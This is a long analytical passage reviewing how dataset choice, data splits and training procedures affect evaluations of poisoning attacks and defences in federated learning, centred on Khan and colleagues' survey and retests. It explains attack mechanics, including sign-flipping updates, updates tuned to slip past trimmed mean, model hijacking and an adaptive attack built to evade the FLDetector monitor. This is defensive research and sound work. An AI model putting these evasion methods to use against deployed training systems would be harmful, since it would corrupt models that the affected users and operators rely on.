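Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. They write in the abstract that around 30% of these papers used only MNIST, but in the body that MNIST makes up 30% of the works. These are different claims, and their list of the 50 papers supports neither. The figures below come from counting the entries in that list.

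| Datasets used | Papers | Share of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, alone or with others | 35 | 70% |
| MNIST alone | 6 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 56% |
| MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 42 | 84% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17 | 34% |
| FEMNIST | 13 | 26% |

Far fewer papers therefore test only on MNIST than the abstract suggests, though many more use it than the 30% given in the body. That figure may be a share of dataset choices instead of papers, since MNIST makes up about 27% of the entries in the list. But that would not explain why Khan and colleagues put FEMNIST at 20%, when it makes up about 10% of the entries and appears in 26% of the papers.

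They also describe an "exclusive reliance" on image classification, which is too strong because their list includes spam emails, Reddit posts, loans and product reviews. Still, eleven of the 50 papers used only MNIST and its variants, which are all small greyscale images.

The two surveys share a few papers, such as Bhagoji and colleagues' work on enlarged updates, so they are not fully independent. Their methods of selecting papers also differed, which may partly explain the gap between 56% and 70%.

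### Use in 2025 and 2026

P V and colleagues, whose literature search covered 2017 to 2026, describe CIFAR-10 and MNIST as still "foundational" and report that more papers now use Fashion-MNIST. They also list the datasets used to test six groups of defences. MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear in all six groups, and ImageNet in one.

Three individual papers also use these datasets, although three examples cannot show how common the practice is. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, designed an attack that lowers a model's accuracy by a chosen amount, such as 10%, and tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) tests a new aggregation method mainly on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, and adds MNIST for some other tests. Lian and colleagues (2026) compared split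 and complete triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

*Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses CIFAR-10 for the clients' task, classifying photographs, and MNIST for the attacker's, reading digits. The attacker adds a computed pattern to each digit so that the model assigns all 3s, for example, to one of its CIFAR-10 classes. This worked on 92.75% of digits, compared with around 10% for earlier methods. The experiment is better evidence that the method works than that it poses a threat, because digit classifiers are so easy to build that nobody would need to hijack a model to get one.

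### Where the images came from

Burges, Cortes and LeCun created MNIST in the early 1990s by modifying a NIST handwriting collection. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the process in *Cold Case*. NIST had released training digits written by Census Bureau employees and test digits written by 500 high-school students, whose writing was much harder to read. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources so that the training and test sets would be alike. They then scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 by 28 image. They prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time handled large files slowly.

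Alex Krizhevsky presented CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, in a University of Toronto report in 2009. He and his colleagues labelled pictures from Tiny Images, a much larger collection of thumbnails gathered from the web. CIFAR remains in use, but according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024), Tiny Images is no longer available because it contained offensive images and used derogatory terms as categories.

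Both datasets predate federated learning. MNIST was meant for comparing methods of recognising digits, but it became too easy for that long ago. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that even simple models now exceed 95% accuracy on MNIST, which makes it unsuitable for telling strong models from weak ones.

### Small images and ready-made code

The best-documented explanation is that MNIST is quick and easy to use. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, attribute its popularity to its small size, which lets researchers check an idea quickly, and to the helper functions for loading it in machine-learning libraries. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* gives the same two reasons but cites *Fashion-MNIST* for them, so it is not separate evidence. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026) also mentions simplicity and low computing demand.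 These are informed opinions, not results from asking researchers why they chose a dataset.

Small images should matter even more in federated learning, although this is an inference. Thousands of phones share the training in a real federation, but in a simulation the researcher's own computers have to do the work of every client. Suppose ten clients take part in each of 1,000 rounds, and each goes through 500 images twice per round. The simulation then processes ten million images, or 200 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set. Images of 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR images, and the computation a convolutional network needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. Lian and colleagues' 875 training runs would have needed a very large amount of computation with large photographs.

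But small datasets also limit how many clients a researcher can simulate. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) divides CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among up to 1,000 clients. At that maximum, each client has 50 images, a fifth of which are set aside for validation and local testing. CIFAR-10 is too small to simulate a million phones this way. One workaround is to reuse images. In *Adaptive Dual-Mode Distillation with Incentive Schemes for Scalable, Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), each device draws 6,000 MNIST images with duplicates allowed.

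Fashion-MNIST is a useful test of the convenience explanation. Xiao and colleagues made it as a direct replacement for MNIST, so a researcher can switch by changing only the address from which the program downloads the data. Its images of clothing are also harder to classify than MNIST's digits. In their tests, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, correctly classified 97.3% of the digits but only 89.7% of the clothing.

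Fashion-MNIST, released in 2017, is about as fast to use and as easy to load as MNIST. Yet in Khan and colleagues' list, 24 papers used MNIST without Fashion-MNIST, while only six used Fashion-MNIST without MNIST. Convenience can explain why researchers choose small images over large photographs, but not why so many of them choose MNIST's digits.

### Precedent and comparability

The paper that introduced FedAvg may have helped to establish MNIST and CIFAR in federated learning, but its example alone was not enough to make a dataset popular. McMahan and colleagues tested FedAvg on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their way of dividing data became a standard, used in eight of the 50 defence papers. McMahan and colleagues also trained a model on the works of Shakespeare, with each speaking role as a client, but Shakespeare appears in only one of the 50 defence papers and is not among the 46 datasets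 in the attack papers.

MNIST was already famous. Xiao and colleagues reported in 2017 that it had overtaken both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on Google Trends. Google Trends measures web searches, many of them probably by students, rather than use in research papers, but the result suggests that people who moved into federated learning kept using MNIST.

Researchers say they want results they can compare with earlier ones. *HeteRo-Select* (2025), a paper on choosing which clients take part, copies an earlier paper's set-up exactly so that any difference comes from the method, not the test. It includes MNIST as a "sanity-check" that matches its comparison methods. *Adaptive Dual-Mode Distillation* justifies its datasets as the most commonly used in federated learning. This reasoning is circular, since every paper that follows it makes the same datasets more common. It is still sensible for each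 researcher, because reviewers are likely to ask how a new defence compares with older ones, which have results on MNIST.

Researchers probably also keep using MNIST and CIFAR because little attack code is published. Source code was public for only eight of the 48 attack papers. Without the code, a researcher has to rebuild an earlier attack from its description or reuse the published numbers, which apply only to the original dataset.

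Sharing a dataset helps less than it seems to, because two experiments are comparable only if the number of clients, the network and the division of the data also match. Even the parameter α, which sets how uneven the clients' data are, means different things in different papers.

### Easy splitting and visible results

Researchers can split MNIST and CIFAR among clients in many different ways. All ten classes are equally common in CIFAR-10 and nearly so in MNIST, so an experimenter can give every client the same number of images and control exactly how unevenly the labels are distributed. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) calls MNIST and its variants convenient for this purpose but warns that they may oversimplify the evaluation.

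Balanced classes also make the results of label flipping easy to interpret, though it is an inference that researchers choose these datasets for that reason. In an unbalanced dataset, an attack on one class might change overall accuracy very little or a great deal, depending on how common that class is. The drawback is that real clients' data are seldom balanced.

Another possible reason is that anyone can see whether a reconstruction of a digit or a horse has worked. Zhu and colleagues printed the recovered images next to the originals, and judged a defence by whether the recovered images were recognisable. Reconstructed hospital records are harder to check at a glance. But faces and large photographs are also easy to check, so this explains a preference for images more than a preference for MNIST. It also doesn't explain the choice of dataset in poisoning research, where no image is recovered,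 and MNIST is even more common in the survey of poisoning defences than in the survey of attacks.

### Concentration in machine learning generally

Complaints that researchers reuse a few datasets are much older than federated learning. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) criticised a "hyper-focus" on benchmarks, particularly those in UCI's public archive of datasets. It quoted a journal editor who had complained in 1992 that researchers used the archive to measure accuracy without regard to any larger task. It also argued that the archive had drawn too much effort towards classification and regression (predicting a number). Attacks on federated learning show a similar imbalance, as 46 of the 48 papers attacked classifiers.

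*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers use datasets, explains that benchmarks help set a field's goals as well as measure its progress. It cites critics of incentives that reward better scores at the expense of careful experiments. This would help explain why a dataset can stay popular after most people agree it is too easy.

It appears to be normal for a field to rely heavily on a few datasets. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) examined 204 papers on educational data and found that a relatively small number of datasets were used very often, as earlier reviews had also found. However, the papers used 172 datasets in all, and the average dataset appeared in fewer than two papers, compared with almost three in the survey of attacks on federated learning. The comparison is rough, because educational researchers often need data about a particular course or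 tutoring system, whereas someone who invents an attack can usually test it on any dataset.

### The inference attack that supposedly failed on CIFAR

*Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* argues that simple datasets distort the results of attacks. One of its examples is an attack by Melis and colleagues, which it describes as inferring membership and properties. The review cites Zhu and colleagues as showing that this attack works on MNIST, does much worse on LFW face photographs and fails on CIFAR.

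The original papers do not support this. Melis and colleagues tested their inference attacks on seven datasets, none of which was MNIST or CIFAR. Three contained photographs of people, three contained reviews or essays, and one contained records of places people had visited.

The attacks by Melis and colleagues also did very well on LFW. In one test, participants trained a model to recognise a person's gender, and the attacker tried to tell whether a batch of training photographs showed people wearing sunglasses. The attacker computed updates from its own photographs with and without sunglasses, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random batch with the property above a random batch without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack scored 1.0. Across 16 combinations of training task and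 hidden property, the lowest score was 0.91.

In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, image generation with a GAN did poorly outside MNIST. They credited this method to Melis and colleagues, who had run a GAN attack, but only to illustrate its limits. The review thus attributed a result about image generation to a different attack, which doesn't generate images.

The corrected example still supports the narrower argument that testing a GAN attack only on MNIST makes the attack look more effective than it is. But the example is not evidence that membership or property inference depends on simple images.

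Melis and colleagues' work is a better argument for using varied data. Training a text model changes only the embeddings of words in the batch, so an attacker can see which words the batch contained and check whether they include all the words of a particular review. With batches of 32 health-related reviews, 92% of the reviews that the attack identified as training data really were, and it missed none. With batches of 512, the figure fell to 62%, because larger batches contain more words and so produce more false matches. Tests on MNIST or CIFAR would not have revealed this weakness, because image models have no word embeddings.

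Melis and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes sequences such as text, for both of their collections of Yelp reviews. The review also misses this, listing their models as convolutional only and concluding that nobody had studied privacy attacks on recurrent networks.

### The case for keeping MNIST as a first test

One worry about MNIST is that researchers have tuned their methods to the same 10,000 test images for decades. Yadav and Bottou checked this by reconstructing the 50,000 test digits that were never distributed. A small network had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test images and 1.08% on the recovered ones. The official test therefore slightly overstated the network's accuracy, though the margins of error just overlap. The ranking of methods remained broadly the same.

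Yadav and Bottou attribute this to the advantage of comparing methods on the same images. Let $n_{12}$ be the number of test images that the first model gets wrong and the second gets right, and $n_{21}$ the number for which the reverse is true. The first model is worse, with 95% confidence, if

$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

Suppose one model makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170. If the first model alone misclassifies 40 images and the second alone misclassifies 10, the difference of 30 exceeds the 12 required by the formula, so the second model is clearly better on images of this type. Comparing the two error rates separately would not show this, because each has a margin of nearly 0.3 percentage points and the ranges overlap.

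This is a good defence of MNIST for comparing digit readers, but a much weaker one for comparing attacks, because the recovered images are also centred, greyscale digits. They show that a ranking holds for new digits, but not that it holds for photographs or text.

MNIST is still useful for finding mistakes quickly. A researcher can run an attack many times with different random choices to see how much of the result is luck, and can find bugs before spending weeks on a larger model. Khan and colleagues consider the dataset "intrinsically robust" to poisoning. If they are right, a defence's failure on MNIST is strong evidence against it, but its success may be due to the dataset.

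In reconstruction, MNIST was the easiest dataset for Zhu and colleagues' search but the hardest for Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method, so it is not a consistent first test. Failure on MNIST would have been a good reason to abandon the search but not the other method.

### Alternatives and their limits

The best-known alternative is LEAF, Caldas and colleagues' 2018 collection of datasets divided by user. It includes handwriting (FEMNIST), photographs of celebrities (CelebA), tweets (Sentiment140), lines from Shakespeare and Reddit comments. FLamby, from 2022, is a collection of healthcare datasets for cross-silo federations. *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited* also recommends harder image datasets such as ImageNet, Fer2013 (facial expressions) and HAM10000 (skin lesions), although experimenters would still have to decide how to divide these among clients.

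FEMNIST solves only part of the problem. Its clients are real writers, but its images come from the same archive as MNIST and have the same plain backgrounds. Plain backgrounds matter for reconstruction because, with a photograph, the attacker also has to recover the background.

Researchers also tend to use FEMNIST on a small scale. The main tests in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* have 20 clients by default, each with at least 100 images. Khan and colleagues used 300 clients, which they treated as a cross-silo federation. Their version of the dataset has 3,400 writers and 671,585 images, fewer than LEAF's, so results on "FEMNIST" are not always directly comparable either.

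Timing partly explains the low uptake in the earlier survey, since the first attacks on federated learning appeared in 2017, before LEAF. Extra work was another obstacle. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that moving from MNIST to EMNIST with letters means changing the loading code and the network, which has to distinguish more classes. That obstacle is now smaller. *FedAdaVR* (2026), a paper on training when few clients take part, used Flower, a federated-learning toolkit, to download Shakespeare's 1,129 speaking roles. But it still used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for its image tests.

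Datasets large enough to realistically represent federated learning on phones are still hard to use. The Stack Overflow dataset, with 342,477 users and about 136 million examples, is far more realistic than 100 simulated clients but takes far more work to use. A new dataset also has no earlier results to compare with, so researchers who adopt one have to rerun the competing methods.

Hospitals have reason to use federated learning because they can't freely share medical records, which also means they can't easily publish those records as a benchmark. Researchers can download only the datasets that owners were able to release, and these are a poor guide to the data that most need protecting.

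## How the choice of dataset changes the verdict on a defence

A defence against poisoning can look strong on MNIST and weak on other data. Khan and colleagues retested three published defences, and all three did better on MNIST than on FEMNIST. They conclude that MNIST is too easy to show whether a defence works, but their other experiments suggest that how clients train and how the data are divided among them matter at least as much as the images.

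### Two attacks that lower accuracy on everything

An untargeted attack makes the model worse on all inputs, so the attacker, unlike someone planting a backdoor, doesn't have to preserve accuracy on the main task. Khan and colleagues used two such attacks, in which malicious clients compute harmful updates directly.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, devised the first one, which Khan and colleagues call Stat-Opt. The attacker averages the honest clients' updates, notes whether each parameter would rise or fall, and pushes it the other way:

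$$g_{\text{mal}} = -\gamma \, \operatorname{sign}(\bar g)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the honest average, sign turns each of its values into +1 or −1, and γ sets the magnitude of each value a malicious client sends. If the honest average for three parameters is (0.13, −0.02, 0.40) and γ is 2, each malicious client sends (−2, 2, −2). The attacker repeats this every round, so the damage builds up.

The second attack, Dyn-Opt, adds a harmful step to the average of the honest updates, so the malicious update is $\bar g + \gamma d$. The direction $d$ depends on the data, and the attacker searches for the largest $\gamma$ that still gets past the server's defence. This search generally makes Dyn-Opt the stronger attack.

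In most of the tests, the attacker controlled 20% of the clients, knew how the server combined updates and could read every honest update. Fang and colleagues say that an attacker would rarely know this much about honest clients in practice, but they assume it to estimate the worst possible damage.

### Robust aggregation on five numbers

Trimmed mean is a form of robust aggregation that treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values, discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose four honest clients want to change a parameter by 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and a malicious client sends −5. The plain average is −0.896. With $k = 1$, the server discards −5 and 0.16, and the other three values average 0.12. The honest clients' average is 0.13, so the attack shifts the result by only 0.01, and it would shift it by the same amount if the malicious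 client sent −500.

The protection is weaker when the honest clients' values differ widely. Suppose they send −0.30, 0.00, 0.26 and 0.56, which also average 0.13, and the malicious client again sends −5. The server still discards −5, along with 0.56, but the other three values average −0.013, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value, gives 0.12 in the first case and 0 in the second. Krum compares whole updates. If there are $m$ clients and at most $c$ are malicious, the server gives each update $g_i$ a score:

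$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

$N_i$ contains the $m - c - 2$ updates closest to $g_i$, so the server has to guess $c$, just as trimmed mean requires it to choose a $k$ at least as large as the number of malicious clients. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

Trimmed mean and the median have mathematical limits on the error that malicious clients can cause. Fang and colleagues point out that these limits describe only how the error shrinks as the amount of data $n$ grows. An error of $100/\sqrt{n}$ is of the same order as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a rule can satisfy these limits and still produce a poor model.

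### Three kinds of defence

Khan and colleagues classify defences by what the server does with the updates, what information it has, and when the defence acts. A server can filter updates, weight them differently or modify them, for example by clipping. It may have a small clean dataset of its own, as FLTrust requires, and access to either the full updates or only a summary of them. The defence can act before or after aggregation, during the clients' training, or after training ends.

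The three retested defences differ in how they treat updates and in how much past information they need. None needs clean data on the server, but all three need to see each client's full update.

| Defence | Treatment of updates | Information the server needs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Discards extreme values | Updates from the current round | Before aggregation |
| FLDetector | Removes suspicious clients | Updates from several recent rounds | Before aggregation |
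| FedRecover | Replaces updates with estimates | Updates and global models from every round | After training |

FLDetector and FedRecover rely on a history of each client's updates. They might suit a federation of hospitals, but Khan and colleagues consider them incompatible with cross-device training, where a phone takes part in only a few rounds.

### Trimmed mean on four datasets

Khan and colleagues simulated 100 clients for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used 300 randomly chosen writers for FEMNIST. With FedAvg and 20% malicious clients, the Stat-Opt attack lowered the accuracy of a model that used trimmed mean as a defence by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 82% to 66%.

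Their explanation is that honest updates lie close together when the task is easy and clients have similar data, so a malicious update stands out. On harder or more varied data, honest updates are further apart and a malicious one can go unnoticed. In the five-number example, trimmed mean is weak for a slightly different reason. It always discards the same number of values, whether or not they look suspicious, but this does more harm when the honest values are widely spread.

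The training procedure also has a large effect. On MNIST with FedSGD, the attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80% in Khan and colleagues' test, and from 96% to 81% in an earlier study they cite. With FedAvg, accuracy fell only from 98% to 96%, though elsewhere they give this loss as less than 1%. They attribute the difference to FedAvg's speed. It needed 50 rounds, while FedSGD needed 2,000 and so gave the attacker many more chances. But they tuned FedAvg for accuracy and kept FedSGD close to earlier papers' settings, so some of the difference may come from the tuning.

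Models trained on MNIST are not always robust to attack. *FLDetector* (2022), which introduced the defence of the same name, reports that an untargeted attack by 28% of clients lowered accuracy on MNIST from 97.6% to 63.9% even though the server used trimmed mean to combine updates. Fang and colleagues raised the error rate on MNIST from 6% to 23% with trimmed mean, 6% to 32% with the median, and 11% to 77% with Krum.

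Dividing the same images among clients differently can also change the result. Khan and colleagues split Fashion-MNIST in two ways. The first, which they take from Fang and colleagues, puts clients into ten groups and gives each group a large share of one class. This share is called the bias, and the rest of the class goes to the other groups. Clients in the same group have similar data. The second, a Dirichlet split, makes individual clients differ in both their classes and their number of images. The table gives the accuracy of trimmed mean.

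| Split of Fashion-MNIST | No attack | Stat-Opt | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, bias 0.1 (almost IID) | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Groups, bias 0.9 | 84% | 75% | 9 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 88% | 80% | 8 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 (most uneven) | 86% | 59% | 27 |

With α at 0.1, Dyn-Opt reduced accuracy further, to 51%. The images were the same in every row, so their difficulty can't explain why accuracy fell by more than five times as many points with the most uneven split as with the most even one. This is the best evidence that the spread of honest updates is part of the explanation. It also means a test on Fashion-MNIST can be severe or lenient depending on the split.

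The network may matter too. The main CIFAR-10 tests used ResNet-20. In a separate test with AlexNet, an older network, Stat-Opt lowered accuracy under trimmed mean by 28 points, from 70.8% to 42.7%. Other settings may also have differed between the two tests, but the result for trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 varies with the test setup.

### Recovering a poisoned model

A server that identifies malicious clients after they have damaged the model can remove them and train again from the beginning, but this costs the remaining clients a lot of time and data. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, proposed a cheaper method in which the server estimates most of the updates itself. It stores every update and global model during the original training, and then works out how each honest client would have responded to the new model:

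$$\hat g_t = g_t + H_t(\hat w_t - w_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the client's stored update, $w_t$ the stored global model and $\hat w_t$ the model being recovered. $H_t$ approximates how quickly the client's gradient changes with the parameters. Suppose a client's stored gradient was 0.30 when a parameter was 1.0, and $H_t$ is 0.5. If the parameter is now 0.8, the estimated gradient is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 1.0) = 0.20. To limit accumulated errors, the server asks clients for exact updates in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate is unusually large.

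Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover matched full retraining on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, shopping records and movement data from 30 smartphone users. In one MNIST test with 40 malicious clients out of 100, it saved clients 88% of the work of retraining.

Khan and colleagues reproduced the good result on MNIST. Stat-Opt lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 64% and recovered to 72.7%. The recovered models remained 11% below the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19% below it on CIFAR-10. (In a later FEMNIST test, accuracy went from 82% to 66% and back to 74%, which leaves a gap of eight points.)

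These tests differed in more than the dataset. The clients used FedSGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but FedAvg on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 model was a ResNet-20 instead of the simpler network used for the other datasets. Khan and colleagues found that FedAvg led to perfect recovery on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so it should have made recovery easier. The training procedure therefore can't explain the gaps on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10.

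The number of exact updates might explain why the results differ between datasets. The server had far fewer exact updates on the harder datasets, although they made up a larger share of the rounds. Counting the opening rounds and the regular corrections, the experimental settings imply exact updates in about 218 of 2,000 rounds on MNIST, 29 of 200 on FEMNIST and 28 of 100 on CIFAR-10.

How the data was divided also had a clear effect here. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between the original and the recovered accuracy grew from 7% to 12.6% when the bias rose from 0.3 to 0.7, and from 8.2% to 13.3% when α fell from 0.7 to 0.3. A supposedly simple dataset can therefore produce a larger gap than FEMNIST did. However, FedRecover worked well on the smartphone data, which also came from real users who differed from one another.

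The two teams also judge recovery by different standards. Cao and colleagues compare FedRecover with retraining without the malicious clients, while Khan and colleagues compare it with the model before the attack. Removing a fifth of the clients also removes their data, so even retraining might not restore the original accuracy. When Cao and colleagues made the clients' data very uneven, FedRecover and retraining both got worse but stayed close to each other. Lost data can't fully explain the incomplete recovery, though, because Khan and colleagues found it on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 even when there had been no attack.

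Khan and colleagues' most damaging result for FedRecover is that a short retraining was more accurate. FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy with exact updates in 20% of rounds, while retraining for the equivalent 40 rounds reached about 80% without any stored history. FedRecover's stored history took up about 200 gigabytes on MNIST with FedSGD. Even in Cao and colleagues' own results, retraining needed fewer rounds than FedRecover when each client trained on more than about 30 batches per round, though it required much more computation. FedRecover's advantage is thus largest with FedSGD, which Khan and colleagues advise against.

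### Finding the malicious clients

FLDetector makes a similar prediction during training. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and measures how far off the prediction is. It averages these distances over several rounds to give each client a suspicion score. The server then uses a statistical test to check whether the scores fall into more than one group. If they do, it divides the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher scores and restarts training; otherwise, it removes nobody.

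Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on versions of three datasets with small changes to either the images or the labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. On FEMNIST, it flagged no clients. Khan and colleagues explain that FEMNIST's writers differ so much that malicious updates don't stand out from honest ones.

The contrast is dramatic partly because FLDetector flags no clients when its statistical test finds only one group, so it misses every attacker and raises no false alarms. A small change in the scores could change the test's outcome, so the result doesn't show that malicious and honest clients had identical scores.

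The claim that FLDetector fails on FEMNIST also conflicts with the original paper. *FLDetector* reports no missed attackers on that dataset, with 300 writers and 28% of clients malicious. Khan and colleagues treat the results on unaltered data as already known, and don't explain why small alterations would turn complete success into complete failure on FEMNIST but have no effect on MNIST. The claim remains uncertain until someone tests FLDetector on both versions of the data under the same conditions.

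Some other evidence suggests that uneven (non-IID) data make detection harder. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found FLDetector inaccurate in many cases and attributed this to non-IID data, though the paper was promoting a rival method.

Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against FLDetector. A malicious client calculates the update the server expects from it, then adds a harmful step about as long as the usual difference between clients' real and predicted updates. The table shows the results with 20% malicious clients.

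| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients flagged, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients flagged, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST but caught some on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four datasets to learn, so an easier dataset does not necessarily make attackers easier to find. On MNIST with FedSGD, the server would have removed 36 of the 80 honest clients and kept all 20 malicious ones. A strong attack can therefore reveal a defence's weakness even on MNIST, which suggests that the choice of attack matters more for FLDetector than the choice of dataset.

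FedRecover depends on knowing which clients to remove, so detection errors also affect it. When the detector missed 30% of attackers and flagged 30% of honest clients, FedRecover reached only 67% accuracy, compared with an original 82%. It fell 8 to 11 points short even with perfect detection, so the errors account for about 4 to 7 points of the drop. Cao and colleagues had found that such errors made almost no difference in most of their tests.

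### An independent comparison

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested several aggregation rules on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST digits divided by writer. In one test, ten of the 50 clients in each round were malicious, the same proportion (20%) that Khan and colleagues used. These clients trained on randomly labelled images and enlarged their updates. In this test, Multi-Krum averaged the 20 updates with the best scores. The table gives the model's accuracy.

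| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, attacked | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 96.2% | 40.0% | 83.7% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.9% | 43.2% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3% | 24.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 76.9% | 85.1% |

Trimmed mean lost 12.5 points on the digits but only 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the reverse of Khan and colleagues' order. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it started with useful features. The digits also came from real writers, while the other two datasets were split artificially. The order changed again with five malicious clients out of 30, when trimmed mean lost 9.2 points on the digits, 3.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 10.1 on CIFAR-10.

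The column for plain averaging under attack shows that the attack does serious damage on all three datasets without a defence, so the improvement comes from the defences. Khan and colleagues compare trimmed mean with and without an attack. From that comparison alone, a loss of under 1% on MNIST could mean that trimmed mean works well or that the attack would have failed anyway. Testing plain averaging under attack on MNIST as well would show which explanation is right, without a new dataset.

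A badly chosen setting in a defence can matter more than the dataset. When one client in 30 sent enlarged random weights, trimmed mean kept accuracy at 95.3% on the digits, 87.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 86.0% on CIFAR-10. With five such clients, accuracy fell to about 10% on all three, no better than guessing, probably because the server discarded too few values. The median, which has no such setting, kept accuracy at 93.5% on the digits. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a form of trimmed mean, also collapsed on the digits when the server allowed for one malicious client, but reached 93.7% when it allowed for five.

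### Plain averaging with 342,477 users

Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging, which has no defence, in a simulated cross-device federation. They trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users for 1,500 rounds, with 50 users in each round. The Stat-Opt attack did substantial damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but that would mean more than 60,000 compromised devices. The damage shrank as the share of malicious clients fell. They report no effect below 5% in one sentence and below 2% in another.

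Their conclusion that averaging is robust at large scale goes too far. With 2% of clients malicious, a typical round still includes one malicious client, and Fang and colleagues note that a single client can shift a plain average by any amount. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues demonstrated this with one attacker among 30, whose enlarged random weights reduced accuracy to about 10% on every dataset. The Stack Overflow result therefore applies only to Stat-Opt at the strength tested.

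The server's use of FedAdam may also have helped. FedAdam adjusts the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent changes, which could weaken an oversized update. Khan and colleagues mention that an earlier study of FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and shopping records found some effect with as few as 0.01% of clients malicious. Their text experiment differs from their image experiments in data, optimiser and network, so it can't show how much of the robustness comes from scale.

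### Six pitfalls

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and identified six common weaknesses in how researchers test defences. They report all the shares below except the first, which comes from counting their list.

| Weakness | How common it is | Their advice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that are too easy | 12% of papers use only MNIST | Use tasks of varying difficulty, including text |
| Similar data at every client | About 50% use IID data | Use naturally divided data or an uneven split |
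| Slow training | About 40% use FedSGD | Use a procedure that converges quickly |
| Small federations only | 24% test cross-device training | Test at larger scale and count the costs |
| Simple attacks | About 40% rely on attacks such as random updates | Design attacks against the particular defence |
| Overall accuracy only | 4% report results for individual clients | Report accuracy for each client and class |

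Their advice on training is the least convincing. FedAvg makes attacks less damaging, so using it can hide a weak defence, just as an easy dataset can. FedSGD gives the attacker more time and may be the harder test. A researcher who wants to know whether a defence works, rather than whether a whole system is safe, would learn more from using both.

Overall accuracy can understate the damage from an attack when some classes have far more training images than others. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, compared with 42.7% on the balanced dataset, which makes the attack look milder. But average accuracy per class was only 27%. The one large class kept an accuracy of 64.3%, which raised the overall figure. This problem doesn't normally show up in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their classes are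 balanced.

The list omits the harm a defence does when nobody attacks. In the software benchmark *FedSecurity*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) argue that nearly all defences are impractical because they reduce accuracy even without an attack, while real attacks are rare. They recommend defences that switch on only after detecting an attack. Their claim about accuracy may be too broad, since Multi-Krum under attack did better on CIFAR-10 than plain averaging without an attack in Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' tests. Their recommendation also depends on reliable detection, and *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

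Meeting all six recommendations would take a lot of work. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that researchers already hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models, datasets and attackers. Khan and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the same pitfalls, such as testing only in a small federation, apply to attack papers.

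## Retesting poisoning attacks under deployment conditions

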